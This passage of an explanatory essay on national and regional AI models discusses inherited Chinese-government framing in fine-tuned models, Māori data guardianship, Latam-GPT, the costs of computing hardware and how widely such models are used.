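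A model can also inherit political positions from the model it is built on. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including Chinese originals and foreign models built on them, and found none completely free of the Chinese government's framing. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency funded the study. The researchers usually asked each question three times, so the study provides examples but can't reliably show how often the framing appears.

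One example is a model from Abeja, a Japanese company that had received 100 million yen in Japanese government grants to develop AI and used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 as its base. When the researchers asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the model listed the allegations alongside the Chinese government's denials. In one answer, it described itself as "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". The researchers also asked about the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims as Diaoyu. When they added the Chinese name to their question, the model answered that the islands had always belonged to China.

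Testing in one language won't reliably find such answers. When asked in English about Xinjiang, Alibaba's Qwen3 generated a defence of the Chinese government's actions. Its answers in Thai and Hindi cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. A Thai company that adapted the model and checked it only in Thai would miss the problem. SEA-LION's developers, who now use Qwen for some versions, would need to check all the languages they serve.

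Many developers take this risk. Colville and colleagues report that Qwen models were the base for 39% of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025. Chinese developers' licences often don't require a company to name its base model, so users may not know there is anything to check.

Pretraining from scratch avoids inheriting another developer's weights, though a new model can still learn state propaganda from the web. Local control doesn't guarantee freer answers either, because a government that can correct a foreign model's bias can also add its own. Colville and colleagues mention cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates in which local developers adapted Chinese models to censor material on human rights or promote narrower definitions of those rights.

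### Who controls the data

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, kept control of its data by building a speech transcription program much smaller than a chatbot. In 2018, it asked speakers of te reo Māori to record themselves reading sentences aloud. About 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku trained the program on these recordings and reports that it transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy.

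The broadcaster holds the recordings under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship, and considers whether a proposed use would benefit Māori people before it gives access. It has turned down companies that wanted to buy the data. People had contributed their voices to keep the language alive, and Te Hiku did not want a foreign company to sell the language back to them.

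The licence can't protect material that is already online. OpenAI's speech recognition system, Whisper, was trained on 1,381 hours of audio labelled as Māori, several times as much as Te Hiku's volunteers recorded. In 2023, Te Hiku objected that OpenAI had collected this audio without asking Māori communities. A community can therefore decide who uses the recordings it holds, but it can't stop a large developer from building a competing product from other sources.

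Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, usually publishes its datasets, unlike Te Hiku. Anyone can use them, including the largest firms, so commercial models are more likely to improve in those languages. But the people who did the work have little say over the result. A small language community with a history of outsiders taking its resources has more reason to choose Te Hiku's approach than one whose members mainly want ChatGPT to understand them.

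Latam-GPT is an intermediate case. Its 75 institutions supplied data for a common model, and the team plans to release the dataset. Institutions that share a model also share decisions about how it handles disputed history. Bolivia, which lost its coastline to Chile in a war that began in 1879, still demands access to the sea. Both countries supplied data to the model, which a Chilean centre coordinates, and somebody has to decide how it should answer a Bolivian student's question about the war.

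### Should a country buy its own chips?

The economic argument against it is that countries can trade computing power like other services. A country without cheap electricity or a large technology industry can rent chips from one that has both, and spend its own money on teachers, data and software that people need. The first version of Chile's Latam-GPT was trained on Amazon's cloud, and IntelliNews reports that later versions will use a $4.5 million supercomputer at a university in the north of the country. At $2 per chip-hour, the same money would rent 2.25 million chip-hours, enough to repeat Latam-GPT's training 26 times.

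The comparison makes the supercomputer look like slightly worse value than it is, because other researchers can use it for years. But it leaves out the cost of electricity and staff, and chips lose value quickly. A government that buys a machine for one model and then leaves it idle has wasted most of what it spent, which in a poor country could have paid for basic services.

Renting computing power can make a project dependent on its supplier. Microsoft agreed in October 2026 to give Latam-GPT $250,000 in credits for its Azure cloud, on which the model already runs. The credits expire in February 2027, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). Latam-GPT exists partly to reduce dependence on American technology firms, but it now depends on one of them for its operating budget and will have to find other money or negotiate again within months. Microsoft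 will also help draw up the project's technical plan.

Foreign governments can also interrupt access, as the US did in June 2026 when its export controls affected two of Anthropic's models. A country with downloaded weights and some chips of its own would still have been able to run a weaker model.

Countries can reduce the cost by sharing. A group of European universities and companies pretrained EuroLLM, a model with 9 billion parameters, on about 4 trillion tokens, using a publicly funded supercomputer in Barcelona. Portuguese researchers then adapted it for European Portuguese, which has far fewer speakers than the Brazilian variety. According to the *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026), they changed only the last phase of pretraining, which used roughly 100 billion tokens, and then fine-tuned the result. By the usual rule:

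| | Tokens | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared base (EuroLLM) | 4 trillion | About 150,000 | About $300,000 |
| Portuguese adaptation (AMALIA) | About 100 billion | About 3,800 | About $7,600 |

Computing for the base model costs about 40 times as much as computing for the adaptation, and other countries can use the base model without paying for it again. Portugal's government budgeted €5.5 million for AMALIA, so most of that money must have gone on people, data and other work, and cheaper computing would have saved very little.

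Sharing a base model is easier than sharing a finished one, because each country can decide afterwards how its version treats disputed subjects. Governments still have to agree on who may use the computers and for how long. A country with few specialists would probably do better to collect good text and build tests first, then rent computing to adapt a model, and buy chips only if enough projects need them.

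### Do people use these models?

Latam-GPT's main model had only 891 downloads on Hugging Face in a month in mid-2026. R1 1776 had 57,030 in a month, and one small Qwen model had more than 9.5 million over October and November 2025. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company can download a model once and serve a million people with it. But few people can run Latam-GPT themselves, because it needs about 140 gigabytes of memory just to hold its weights.

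A lack of interest in AI doesn't explain this. Microsoft estimates that 24% of Chile's working-age population and 20% of Brazil's used AI in the second quarter of 2026, TeleSemana reports. Most of these people presumably use products from the large firms, which are free or cheap, come with phones and office software, and do better at most tasks. A local model has to be much better on subjects such as Peruvian cooking before people will open a second app for it.

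Corrected models can also disappear from the market. OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* shows that no company has offered Microsoft's retrained version of R1 through that service since 12 December 2025, eight months after its release. Newer models had overtaken R1 by then, and Microsoft's corrections did not carry over to them.

Some regional models reach users through other products. The Indonesian technology company GoTo and its partner Indosat built their Sahabat-AI models on a version of SEA-LION, itself adapted from a Google model. CENIA and Microsoft plan case studies in education, health and public services, where a ministry could choose Latam-GPT for everyone who uses a service.

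Latam-GPT's data could reach more people than the model does. If the team publishes its 297 billion tokens, OpenAI or Google could add them to their next pretraining run, and ChatGPT or Gemini might then answer a question about Guatemala correctly for someone who has never heard of Latam-GPT. CENIA would not control how those companies used the text or how their models answered other questions about Guatemala.
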